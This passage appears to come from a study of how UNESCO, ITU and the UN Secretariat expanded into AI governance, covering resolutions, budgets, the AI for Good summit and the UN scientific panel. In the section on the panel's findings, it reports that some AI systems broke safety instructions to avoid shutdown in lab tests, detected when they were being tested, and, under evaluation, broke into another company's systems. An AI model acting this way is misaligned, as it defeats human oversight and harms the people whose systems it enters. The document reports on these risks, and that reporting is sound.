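UNESCO's staff had no open conflict with a powerful member over AI. The United States was absent, and China, the largest economy among the remaining members, helped UNESCO organise a conference on AI and education in Beijing in May 2019. One conference on education is thin evidence that China led the work on the Recommendation, so it gives only weak support to the explanation, based on Liu's theory, that staff might have taken up AI because China was interested. The American absence shows that UNESCO could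 take on a major new subject without the member that had once been its largest funder.

Experts appointed by the Director-General wrote the first draft, including the tasks for UNESCO's staff. Governments then removed the index, narrowed the scope and added restrictions on AI, so they are unlikely to have overlooked those tasks. They decided that UNESCO should help countries apply the Recommendation but not publish comparisons of them.

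Many governments arguably wanted this text, whoever proposed it. The OECD's principles came from a body of fewer than 40 states, while at UNESCO every member had a vote. Developing countries in particular had reason to want a universal text. The experts' draft already noted that low- and middle-income countries had been underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics. The adopted version kept that passage and added references to the right to development and to fair access to the technology for every country.

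Later participation also suggests that governments wanted the standard. By June 2025 more than 70 countries had taken part in UNESCO's voluntary readiness assessments, and the ministers in Bangkok came mainly from the Asia-Pacific region, Africa and Latin America. Some of this demand may have followed from UNESCO's offer of free advice. But UNESCO's staff could not have produced the support of 193 member states, and UNESCO records that the General Conference adopted the Recommendation by acclamation. Most likely, UNESCO and its experts proposed a standard that governments outside the OECD already had reasons to want.

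## How did ITU move from telecommunications to AI, and how did its members respond?

Nearly all of ITU's founding purposes concern telecommunications, so they gave its staff less room to work on AI than those of UNESCO or the OECD. The staff entered the field in June 2017, when ITU hosted the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American charity that runs technology competitions. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General wrote for the Council, dates the organisation's AI work to 2017 and gives the aim of that work as finding practical uses of AI for global problems.

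ITU's member states did not adopt a general resolution on AI until 2022. The Plenipotentiary Conference, their highest decision-making body, had met in 2018 without adopting one, so the summit ran for five years before governments voted on what ITU should do about AI.

### Resolutions that followed the work

ITU has separate sectors for radio, technical standards and development. The Plenipotentiary Conference directs the whole organisation, but the standards and development sectors also have their own conferences, which can give staff further instructions. Each of these three conferences has adopted a resolution on AI.

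| Year | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | First AI for Good summit | ITU staff and outside partners |
| 2022 | Resolution 214, on AI and telecommunications | Plenipotentiary Conference, Bucharest |
| 2024 | Resolution 101, on AI standards | Standardization assembly, New Delhi |
| 2025 | Resolution 91, on AI in telecommunication development | Development conference, Baku |

Resolution 214 is titled "Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies". The title ties AI to ITU's traditional subject, and the two are connected in practice because AI helps run modern networks and most people reach AI services over them. But "information and communication technologies" normally includes computers and software, so the phrase could cover almost any AI system. Governments that wanted ITU to stay close to telecommunications could accept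 the title, as could those that wanted it to do more.

The resolution's text came from member states. It combined a proposal from the United States and Canada with one from European governments, according to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski on CircleID. The United States therefore helped write the resolution it would try to narrow four years later.

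ITU staff had started the AI for Good summit without a resolution. Resolution 101 brought it into the formal mandate, and staff could then cite the resolution as a reason to expand the summit. In 2026 a senior official told the Council that the standardization assembly had instructed staff to continue supporting AI for Good, and asked for money on that basis.

MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that Egypt's communications ministry proposed the Baku resolution, answered objections from regional groups and individual countries, and secured a consensus. The resolution directs ITU's development sector to provide technical assistance and training, mainly to developing countries. Egypt also led the negotiations that made AI a core theme of a study group on digital transformation, which Egypt will chair from 2026 to 2029. This account relies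 on Egyptian officials, who have reason to stress their own part, but other governments had to agree. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union's *WTDC 25 Provisional Final Report* (2025) counts 160 member states at the conference.

The Council, the body of 48 states that supervises ITU between Plenipotentiaries, had been pushing in the same direction. According to ITU (2025), the Council's June 2025 session called for more work on AI, more training, and help for the least developed countries with their AI policies.

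### More than a hundred activities

By 2025 ITU had so many AI activities that its Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ordered a review to identify them. Staff listed over 100 and rated each for strategic importance, risk, funding and potential to grow. They then considered whether to expand, maintain or close each one. They also matched the activities to ITU and UN resolutions, which suggests that some of the work had developed without close reference to a mandate, although the published summary does not name any activity that lacked one.

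The activities vary widely in how much they have to do with telecommunications:

| Link to telecommunications | Examples |
|---|---|
| Close | Standards for using AI to run 5G networks; automated monitoring of the radio spectrum; predicting the quality of a connection |
| Partial | Security standards for AI agents; AI-based image compression; maps of places that mobile disaster alerts cannot reach |
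| Slight | An AI advice service for small farmers in Lesotho; a robotics contest for young people; a joint statement on children's rights |

ITU also trains officials in AI governance. Its course began in Geneva in October 2025 with participants from 33 countries. Participants learn about ethics, cybersecurity and law, then draft five-year governance plans. Other staff help governments write national AI strategies and set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under a regulator's supervision. UNESCO and the OECD advise governments on much the same questions.

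Very little of the list deals with advanced AI risk. The closest item is a standards group's work on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The group is drafting standards on the threats agents pose, how to establish trust in them and how to verify their identity. If a network could reliably identify whose agent was making a request, the owner of a computer system would find it easier to block an intruder or trace it afterwards. The draft standards concern network security more than the behaviour of the models. An academic advisory body is also preparing a report that will discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

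ITU's count of more than 470 AI standards and related publications includes drafts as well as finished texts. The review found over 40 staff acting as "AI curators" for the AI for Good programme, but many of them presumably do this alongside another job, so the figure does not mean that ITU has 40 AI posts.

### A platform and a commission

AI for Good has grown from a yearly summit into a year-round operation supported by more than 50 UN partners. The 2025 summit and a UN meeting on the information society held at the same time drew over 11,000 people from 169 countries. The programme also runs an online network with 55,000 members, a start-up competition and almost daily webinars. Its AI skills programme works with Google's charitable arm and another foundation to set up school clubs in five African countries.

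Much of this is orchestration in Abbott and colleagues' sense. ITU cannot order a company to share its technology or a university to train teachers, but it can offer them an audience of ministers and the prestige of a UN event. According to the Secretary-General's report, AI for Good also creates "viral moments" that raise ITU's visibility and credibility within the UN system. The platform has brought in paying members too. Staff told the Council that about 20 had joined ITU through it.

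In July 2026 ITU added an AI for Good Global Commission. ITU modelled it on the Broadband Commission, which it founded with UNESCO in 2010 to bring ministers, company executives and heads of UN agencies together to promote internet access. Critics objected that the new commission excluded civil society. ITU listed civil society among the participants in that month's events in Geneva, which included the summit and the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But a campaign group has much less influence at a week of public meetings than it would with a seat on a standing body. Orchestration leaves the choice of partners largely to the organiser. A commission of officials and executives is likely to hear more about what AI can do for development than about who might be harmed.

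### How ITU makes a standard

Unlike the summit, ITU's standards originate with its members, who write them. A government, company or research institute that belongs to the standards sector proposes a new subject by submitting a paper to one of the study groups. If the group accepts the subject, members appoint an editor, often from the organisation that proposed it. Engineers from interested members then revise the draft over a series of meetings until nobody has a serious objection. ITU staff arrange the meetings, circulate the documents and advise on procedure.

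For most technical texts, the study group then consents to the draft and posts it online for four weeks of comments. If nobody raises a substantive problem, the draft becomes an ITU Recommendation without a vote. Texts with implications for policy or regulation follow a slower procedure, which requires formally consulting member states and gives companies no say in the final decision.

Recommendation F.748.44 shows how far the subject matter has moved. It belongs to the F series, on telecommunication services other than the telephone, but it concerns benchmarks for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models.

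A shared testing method could help with safety, because two governments cannot easily agree on which models are dangerous if they measure them differently. But no developer has to run an ITU test unless a national law or a contract refers to it. Leading developers also change their models every few months, so tests agreed by consensus at periodic meetings may become outdated.

The procedure favours members that can afford to send engineers to many meetings. It also makes it hard for staff to expand this part of ITU's work on their own. They can organise workshops to raise interest in a subject, but they depend on members to submit proposals and do the drafting. If most governments and companies lost interest in AI standards, the study groups would have few proposals to discuss.

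### A million francs for AI for Good

Sponsors were supposed to pay for AI for Good. The list of voluntary contributions for 2025 in ITU (2026) includes 20,000 Swiss francs (CHF) from the organisation Innovate Australia for that year's summit. Governments fund some of ITU's other AI work. Japan paid for a series of workshops on AI standards in Asia, and South Korea supports a project on digital infrastructure.

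The staff have recently begun to ask the Council for money as well. In 2025 the Council agreed to put some of ITU's 2024 savings into an AI Fund. In March 2026 the Secretary-General requested another CHF 1 million from the 2025 savings, to be spent over two years. The money would support the instructions of the 2024 standardization assembly and "reinforce ITU's leadership in AI and innovation", according to ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026). It would be about 0.3% of ITU's spending over two years if spending stayed at the CHF 164.3 million budgeted for 2025.

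The Council discussed the request at length, although the sum was small. ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026) records that several councillors supported the request because it would help ITU remain a leader on AI within the UN. One asked exactly how staff would spend the money and how much ITU was already spending on AI, given that outside donors were meant to fund such work. Another pointed out that AI had already received a share of the 2024 savings and asked whether this would now happen every year. The Deputy Secretary-General replied that the money would fund the programme between sponsorship payments and would not become a permanent charge on the regular budget.

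ITU's staff asked the Council for CHF 1 million for "AI initiatives", but some councillors refused to decide until they had more information. After a smaller group met twice and reached a compromise, the Council approved the full amount. Its resolution restricts the money to 18 consultants and short-term project staff for AI for Good in 2026 and 2027. That comes to about CHF 56,000 each over two years, so few of them can be working full-time for the whole period. ITU was meanwhile cutting its use of consultants elsewhere to save money.

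The same meeting illustrated critics' complaint that AI distracts ITU from its core tasks. Governments must notify ITU of planned satellites so that their radio signals do not interfere with one another. ITU's rules give staff four months to process some of these filings, but processing was taking about 14. In December 2025 alone, ITU received filings for around 200,000 satellites. The Secretary-General had first proposed CHF 500,000 to reduce the backlog, half of what AI was to receive. The Council doubled this to CHF 1 million and put CHF 500,000 less into reserves.

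The backlog arose because satellite operators began filing for huge constellations faster than ITU could hire and train engineers, and because ITU's software was out of date. AI did not cause it, but a government that depends on the satellite work could still reasonably ask why staff had initially put twice as much towards a summit and its related programmes.

The disagreement over principle came up again when the Council discussed the financial plan for 2028–2031. Several councillors thought a dedicated fund for AI would be premature and wanted AI for Good to remain voluntarily funded. Others replied that donations were too uncertain for an organisation with ITU's ambitions, and that relying on them could be unfair to developing countries. Russia, which attended as an observer, proposed an outside review of all ITU's activities and a group of experts to decide how to match resources to the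 organisation's purposes.

### The American proposal

The United States supported a general resolution on AI in 2022, when Joe Biden was president. Its policy changed under Donald Trump, and at the Baku conference in November 2025 it called for ITU to return to its core tasks. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the country was leaving 66 international organisations, but not ITU.

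The United States wanted a narrower ITU under the same leadership. According to Convergencia Latina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026), Arielle Roth, the head of the American telecommunications agency, opposed any move to turn ITU into an internet regulator but supported a second term for Bogdan-Martin, who is American.

Before the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, the United States submitted *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), which asked governments to leave ITU's constitution and convention unchanged. The United States argued that members could change the organisation's policies more efficiently by revising resolutions. It proposed using resolutions to reduce ITU's role in AI, which had also grown through resolutions.

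Its proposed changes to Resolution 214 were drastic. In Rutkowski's account, they would have:

- replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"
- removed references to concerns that members share about AI
- prohibited ITU from doing work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics.

"Super intelligence" usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. If delegates had read it that way, the resolution would no longer have covered most of ITU's AI work, such as software that balances traffic on a phone network. The American drafters may simply have wanted a different name for AI.

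The prohibition would have had more practical effect. It would probably have ended the governance course and the help with national AI strategies, and it could have prevented ITU from helping to run the UN's new dialogue on AI governance. It would not have affected standards for networks, radio and image compression. The work on AI agents is harder to classify, because a security standard is a technical document that regulators may later adopt.

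Five other proposals to revise the resolution came from African states, European administrations, Australia, the Arab states, and a group made up of China, India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski describes these as modest. He wrote to defend the existing resolution, so his summary of the American text is not neutral. But the number of other proposals suggests that many governments expected to amend the resolution without drastically cutting ITU's role.

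### What governments agreed in Doha

The conference ended on 27 November 2026. Of ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the legal record of what the conference adopted. The delegates also re-elected Bogdan-Martin with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). Very few members voted against her, whatever they thought of the expansion into AI that she had led since 2023.

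*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of ITU's closing announcement, in which AI comes first among the priorities. Governments agreed that ITU should promote the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies, support international AI standards and good practice for more efficient and resilient communications, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. They also endorsed work on cities that use AI.

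The announcement of these priorities refers to "AI technologies", which suggests that the American change of name failed, although a press release need not follow a resolution's wording. It does not mention AI governance, regulation or ethics. This may mean that governments accepted part of the American prohibition, or that they kept the old text and staff chose uncontroversial language for the press. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts. As of early December, the public therefore cannot tell whether ITU may continue its work on AI governance.

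The announced priorities still include standards and training, which account for much of what ITU was already doing, so they rule out a complete retreat. Their emphasis on communications is closer to what the United States wanted than the full list of activities in the Secretary-General's report is.

### Who drove the growth?

ITU's staff began working on AI longer before they had a formal mandate than the staff of UNESCO or the OECD did. Five years passed between the first summit and Resolution 214. Governments approved ITU's budgets in that period and could have objected to the summit, so they at least tolerated it, but there is no sign that they ordered it.

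The funding fits the same pattern. AI for Good ran on sponsorship for years before the Council put savings into it, and Council members are still arguing about whether to fund it regularly. Staff may have found some of the sponsors before they planned the events, and a sponsor can influence the programme of a summit more easily than the text of a resolution.

ITU is also the clearest case so far of conflict with a powerful member. The Trump administration wanted to prohibit work that the staff were doing and seeking to expand. But the conflict arose late. The United States was among the governments that proposed a resolution on AI in 2022, so the staff did not defy it in the early years. American support for Bogdan-Martin's re-election also suggests the administration objected more to parts of the programme than to the person in charge of it.

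Member states appear to have led ITU's move into AI. North American and European governments proposed the 2022 resolution, and Egypt proposed the one adopted in Baku. ITU staff may have encouraged them privately, and both resolutions gave the staff more to do. But unlike UNESCO's Recommendation, neither resolution began as a draft by experts whom the head of the secretariat had appointed.

A sceptic could even argue that the staff mattered little, because Chinese companies and agencies brought AI into the standards groups and developing countries created the demand for training. Chinese companies have been prominent in ITU's standards work for years. ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, for example, proposed standards for facial recognition. Many developing countries use ITU standards when they buy equipment, so a company gains a commercial advantage if a standard resembles its own product. A Chinese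 official, Houlin Zhao, also headed ITU when AI for Good began.

The argument is persuasive for standards in general, because members must propose and draft them. It is harder to say how much of the work is Chinese, because the Secretary-General's report does not break down the 470 standards and publications by who proposed them. Zhao's nationality is weak evidence of Chinese influence on the summit, since ITU staff are barred from taking instructions from any government and the programme kept growing under his American successor.

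The evidence of demand from developing countries is stronger. Egypt negotiated the Baku resolution, African and Arab states submitted proposals for Doha, and the Council asked for help for the poorest members. Most ITU members are developing countries with one vote each, which makes them a powerful constituency for free training and advice. But almost all of this evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, when AI for Good was already eight years old. Demand from these countries therefore explains the work's continued growth much better than the summit's origin.

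Both staff and members therefore drove ITU's expansion into AI. Staff created AI for Good and built a following for it, while members with their own interests brought many AI standards into the study groups. The resolutions linked the two efforts and gave developing countries a claim on both.

Liu's theory predicts that staff will pull back from a subject when their organization's most powerful member opposes it. ITU's staff had not done so by the spring of 2026, when they asked for more money for AI even though the United States had called in Baku for a return to core tasks. They may have judged that the support of many smaller members would protect them. But the 18 consultants and project staff are temporary, and when their funding ends, the Council will have to decide again whether to pay for AI for Good.

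## How did the UN Secretariat gain a role in AI?

When they took up AI, the OECD had economists, UNESCO had a programme on the ethics of science, and ITU had engineers. The UN Secretariat in New York had no technical agency of its own, but Secretary-General António Guterres could appoint advisers, publish proposals and put them before the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote.

### An envoy with a small office

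UN Secretary-General António Guterres began with new technologies in general, of which AI was only one. In a 2018 strategy, he announced that he intended to appoint an envoy on technology. His High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation described the envoy's role in its June 2019 report, as did his Road Map for Digital Cooperation in 2020, and he appointed the first envoy in 2021. This chronology appears in *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, whose experts examine the Secretary-General's spending requests. The committee got the chronology from the Secretariat, and it lists no General Assembly decision before the appointment.

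By November 2024 the envoy's office had nine staff and two vacancies. Three of the nine were junior experts, whose governments usually pay for them. The office had received $5.3 million in voluntary contributions since the start of 2021, including $1.8 million from the European Union and $1.5 million from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity.

An office of that size could not run large AI programmes, so its staff concentrated on coordinating other people's. In 2021, they and the UN's economic and social department surveyed the digital work of more than 40 UN bodies and collected over 500 entries. They told the budget experts that the results had helped them find gaps, which organisational ecology would call empty niches, and position the office's later activities.

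### The advisory body's proposals

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres created the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its members included academics, politicians and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. The office of Guterres's technology envoy served as the body's secretariat, which gave the office a role in AI governance before any government had voted to give it one.

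The body published interim recommendations within two months and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. That month, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation attached to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact included some of the body's ideas, and the General Assembly worked out the details in a resolution the following year.

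A draft of the final report, dated July 2024, circulated before publication. Fiona Alexander, a former official of the US Department of Commerce, listed its proposals in an article for CEPA, a think tank in Washington. They fared as follows:

| Proposal in the July 2024 draft | What governments did by August 2025 |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel to report every year on emerging risks and gaps in governance | Created a panel, but limited it to summarising existing research and barred it from prescribing policy |
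| A policy dialogue twice a year | Created a dialogue once a year, lasting up to two days |
| A global AI fund | Asked for a report on ways to finance AI training and capacity in poorer countries |
| An AI office in New York to manage the new bodies | Created no AI office, but asked the Secretary-General to propose a broader digital one |
| A capacity development network, a standards exchange and a data framework | Included none of them in the 2025 resolution |

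The negotiators put the draft Compact under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless somebody objects by a deadline. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and European governments objected, partly because of the AI proposals.

Alexander suspected the Secretariat of manoeuvring, because the core proposals had appeared in the draft Compact while the advisory body was still debating its report. The timing is suggestive, but the interim recommendations had been public since December 2023, and diplomats could have borrowed from them without help from staff. Alexander also complained that the body had ignored most of the feedback from its consultations. *AI Governance Beyond 2025* (Goel, Nilkanth and Singh, 2025) cites other critics, who questioned how well the body represented civil society and poorer countries. They also found little in its report on how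 the new institutions would work with existing ones.

### A digital office instead of an AI office

Governments dropped the plan for an AI office, but in paragraph 72 of the Compact they asked Guterres to propose an office that would build on the envoy's office and coordinate digital work across the UN. He proposed the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which now does much of what the AI office would have done.

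He asked for ten new posts and for six existing ones, including the envoy's, to be moved from voluntary funding to the regular budget. The total cost would be $2.7 million in 2025 and $3.4 million in 2026. According to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future*, the budget experts supported moving the six posts but advised against the ten new ones until the office's functions were clearer. Britain was disappointed by the proposed cuts to funding for the Pact, and the United States, then under Joe Biden, spoke in favour of the Pact and the Compact.

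The Assembly approved the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) on 24 December 2024, and the envoy's office became ODET on 1 January 2025, according to an ODET press release (2025). It is unclear how many of the ten new posts the Assembly granted. Moving the existing posts to the regular budget mattered more for the office's survival, because posts funded that way do not depend on a donor renewing a grant.

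Komaitis (2024), in *Digital Governance Needs the IGF More Than It Needs a New UN Office*, saw ODET as the return of a failed idea. Komaitis recalls that in 2023 the UN suggested a Digital Cooperation Forum to coordinate digital policy and oversee the Compact. The proposal won no support from the wider internet community, but the new office received similar functions. Governments had also asked when the office's mandate would come up for renewal, and Komaitis objected to Guterres's answer that the work was "an ongoing function".

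Komaitis was arguing for more money for the Internet Governance Forum, an older UN meeting that competes for the same attention, and "no support" is a strong claim about a large community. But the history resembles that of the World Food Programme, another proposal that staff revived after governments had rejected it. Governments also shaped the office. The Secretariat told the budget experts that member states had asked for "emerging technologies" in the name and mandate, and for work on AI capacity in developing countries.

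### Resolution 79/325

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the scientific panel and the dialogue. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting *Terms of reference and modalities*, usually called resolution 79/325.

Under the resolution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They publish one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see fit. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. It meets alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside existing events, starting with ITU's AI for Good summit. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, which excludes some of the uses that could do the most harm.

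Governments weakened the Dialogue as they negotiated. Under a June 2025 draft, it would eventually produce a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. By July, the planned outcome was a negotiated declaration. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will only consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

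The negotiators also argued about who could influence the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

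Both sides were wary of UN staff. Oweke writes that UN bodies were competing for scarce donor money, fighting over mandates and lobbying governments to strengthen their position. Governments therefore wanted staff to give the panel only administrative and logistical help. They were unwilling to make ODET the panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on the UN bodies that already worked on AI.

The resolution asks the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" from across the UN system, without naming or excluding ODET. Guterres's officials then gave ODET the coordinating role. The panel's first report lists 21 people who supported its work. Nine of them work for ODET, including its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, who is the coordinator. Nine rapporteurs came from ITU, UNESCO and other parts of the UN, and three editors from the United Nations University.

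Governments got the broad support they had asked for, but ODET, the office they had not wanted in charge, became the coordinator. If Oweke's account is right, this is close to what delegation theorists call slippage, because staff used the discretion a vague instruction gave them to move towards an outcome that governments had tried to avoid. But this is one negotiator's account, and no government appears to have protested publicly about ODET's role.

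Johnson found that staff who help design a new organisation tend to protect it from governments. The AI panel's design fits that pattern only partly. No body of government delegates approves the panel's reports line by line, as happens with the IPCC's summaries, but richer governments had themselves argued for that independence.

### Forty members and a recorded vote

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. ITU, ODET and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, according to Citizen Portal's report on a UN briefing, *UN announces independent international scientific panel on AI approved by General Assembly*. Guterres then recommended a list of 40. Staff therefore had considerable influence over who joined, although governments could nominate candidates and had to approve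 the list as a whole.

The United States asked for a recorded vote when the list reached the Assembly in February 2026. Members voted 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank.

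The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to return to its work on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United States did not want the UN to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. But America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list.

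The United States objected only after the Assembly had created both bodies by consensus in August 2025, when Donald Trump was already president. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that at the same meeting the United States demanded a vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. It could have done the same for AI but chose not to. Perhaps the administration had not yet settled its position, or it decided that the weakened text was not worth opposing.

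Two Americans and two Chinese researchers sit on the panel. Its members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### What the panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write. After a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, it released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. Its main findings include:

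- **Speed.** AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. In one study that the panel cites, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.
- **Concentration.** The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.
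- **Control.** Nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.
- **Evidence.** Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late.

The panel covers advanced AI risk alongside health, schools, jobs, human rights and the environment, but gives it far more attention than UNESCO's Recommendation does. The panel did no experiments because its mandate is to summarise existing research. It contributed a description of the problem that scientists from about 38 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, broadly accept.

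The panel can also react to events. In September it announced its first thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief is about an incident in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Is the panel independent?

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the panel's independence a week after the report appeared. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made three main complaints in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*.

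Resolution 79/325 required the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", so the panel needed donors. The report acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation built on technology wealth. It does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues would prefer a common pool, so that no donor's money goes to a particular piece of work.

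They also wanted to know more about the members. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest when they applied, but the report contains no individual declarations. The omission matters because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The critics also objected that the panel's secretariat is part of ODET, which has policy goals of its own.

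They also criticized the panel's methods. The panel warns that AI developers often assess their own products, yet it relies on developers' evidence for many of its own claims about what AI can do. It also emphasizes catastrophic risk without explaining how it ranked its subjects, and the ranking resembles the research interests of some of its best-known members.

Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. The panel already has some protection, because its members have promised not to take instructions from any government and its three editors answer to the panel, not to ODET, for the content of its publications. Dignum also served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so this criticism does not come from someone who opposed the idea from the start. The missing declarations are the most serious complaint and probably the easiest to fix. The complaint that the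 panel gives too much space to catastrophic risk is weaker, since a panel asked to assess risks has to cover the most severe ones, but readers could judge it better if the panel explained how it chose its priorities.

### The Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. (The EU's diplomatic service counted more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.)

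The Dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, but no negotiated text. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four points on which they saw agreement emerging:

1. AI could do much for development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build their own capacity.
2. Large gaps in computing power, data and skills persist between countries and call for investment and cooperation.
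3. Governments and developers must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The panel had presented its report on the first day, but none of the four points mentions loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Few governments would object to any of them. The fourth also supports a continuing role for the UN, though the co-chairs who wrote it are diplomats rather than UN staff.

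Officials in Geneva that week did not expect much more soon. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, thought binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also seek the "common understandings" that resolution 79/325 calls for.

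### Universal membership and the charge of a power grab

The Secretariat based its claim to a role in AI on the UN's universal membership. Guterres said the panel would let all member states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity, The Republic reported. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, hoped the Dialogue would be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945.

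This framing appeals most to developing countries, which have little part in the G7 or the OECD. Their negotiating bloc, the Group of 77 and China, asked for "full inclusion" in shaping AI governance and for help building capacity. The framing is also hard to rebut, because the UN is the only one of these forums where nearly every government can speak. But broad membership does not give the staff any particular knowledge of AI, and a forum in which the United States and Saint Kitts and Nevis have the same vote may not suit a technology that two countries dominate.

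Alexander made the harshest criticism, writing that the AI proposals looked like "a backroom UN power grab". Alexander feared they would give China and other authoritarian governments more control over AI and duplicate the work of more open UN agencies. The American delegate made a similar complaint of overreach in 2026, but represented an administration with a very different view of the UN from Biden's.

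The UN replies that it has not taken any power. The panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, a page from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, stressed that member states had established the Dialogue.

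That answers the charge that the UN is regulating AI. Nothing in resolution 79/325 allows staff or panel members to bind a state or a company. Alexander's fear of authoritarian control has not come true so far either. China has as many panel members as the United States, and the governments that fund the panel are all democracies. The reply does not address Alexander's narrower complaint that officials used the process to enlarge their own office, which has some merit. An envoy's office funded by donations became a permanent part of the Secretariat just over a year after the advisory body's first recommendations, and it now coordinates support for the panel. "Power grab" is still a poor description, since governments could have refused the office and did refuse several other proposals.

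### Whose idea was it?

Staff clearly acted before governments asked them to, which answers the first question of the initiative test. Guterres planned a technology envoy six years before the Compact and created the advisory body 11 months before it. However, the lead on AI itself was much shorter than ITU's. By October 2023 the G7 and the British government were also working on AI governance, so Guterres was not taking up a subject that governments had neglected.

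Donor funding came first, and the regular budget later took over posts that donors had been paying for. The donors do not seem to have dictated the AI proposals. The EU was the office's largest donor, yet European governments were among those that objected to the draft Compact under the silence procedure. The evidence is less clear for the panel. Its donors paid for a task that the Assembly had already approved, but ODET's staff raised the money, and without it the panel might not have produced a report in July.

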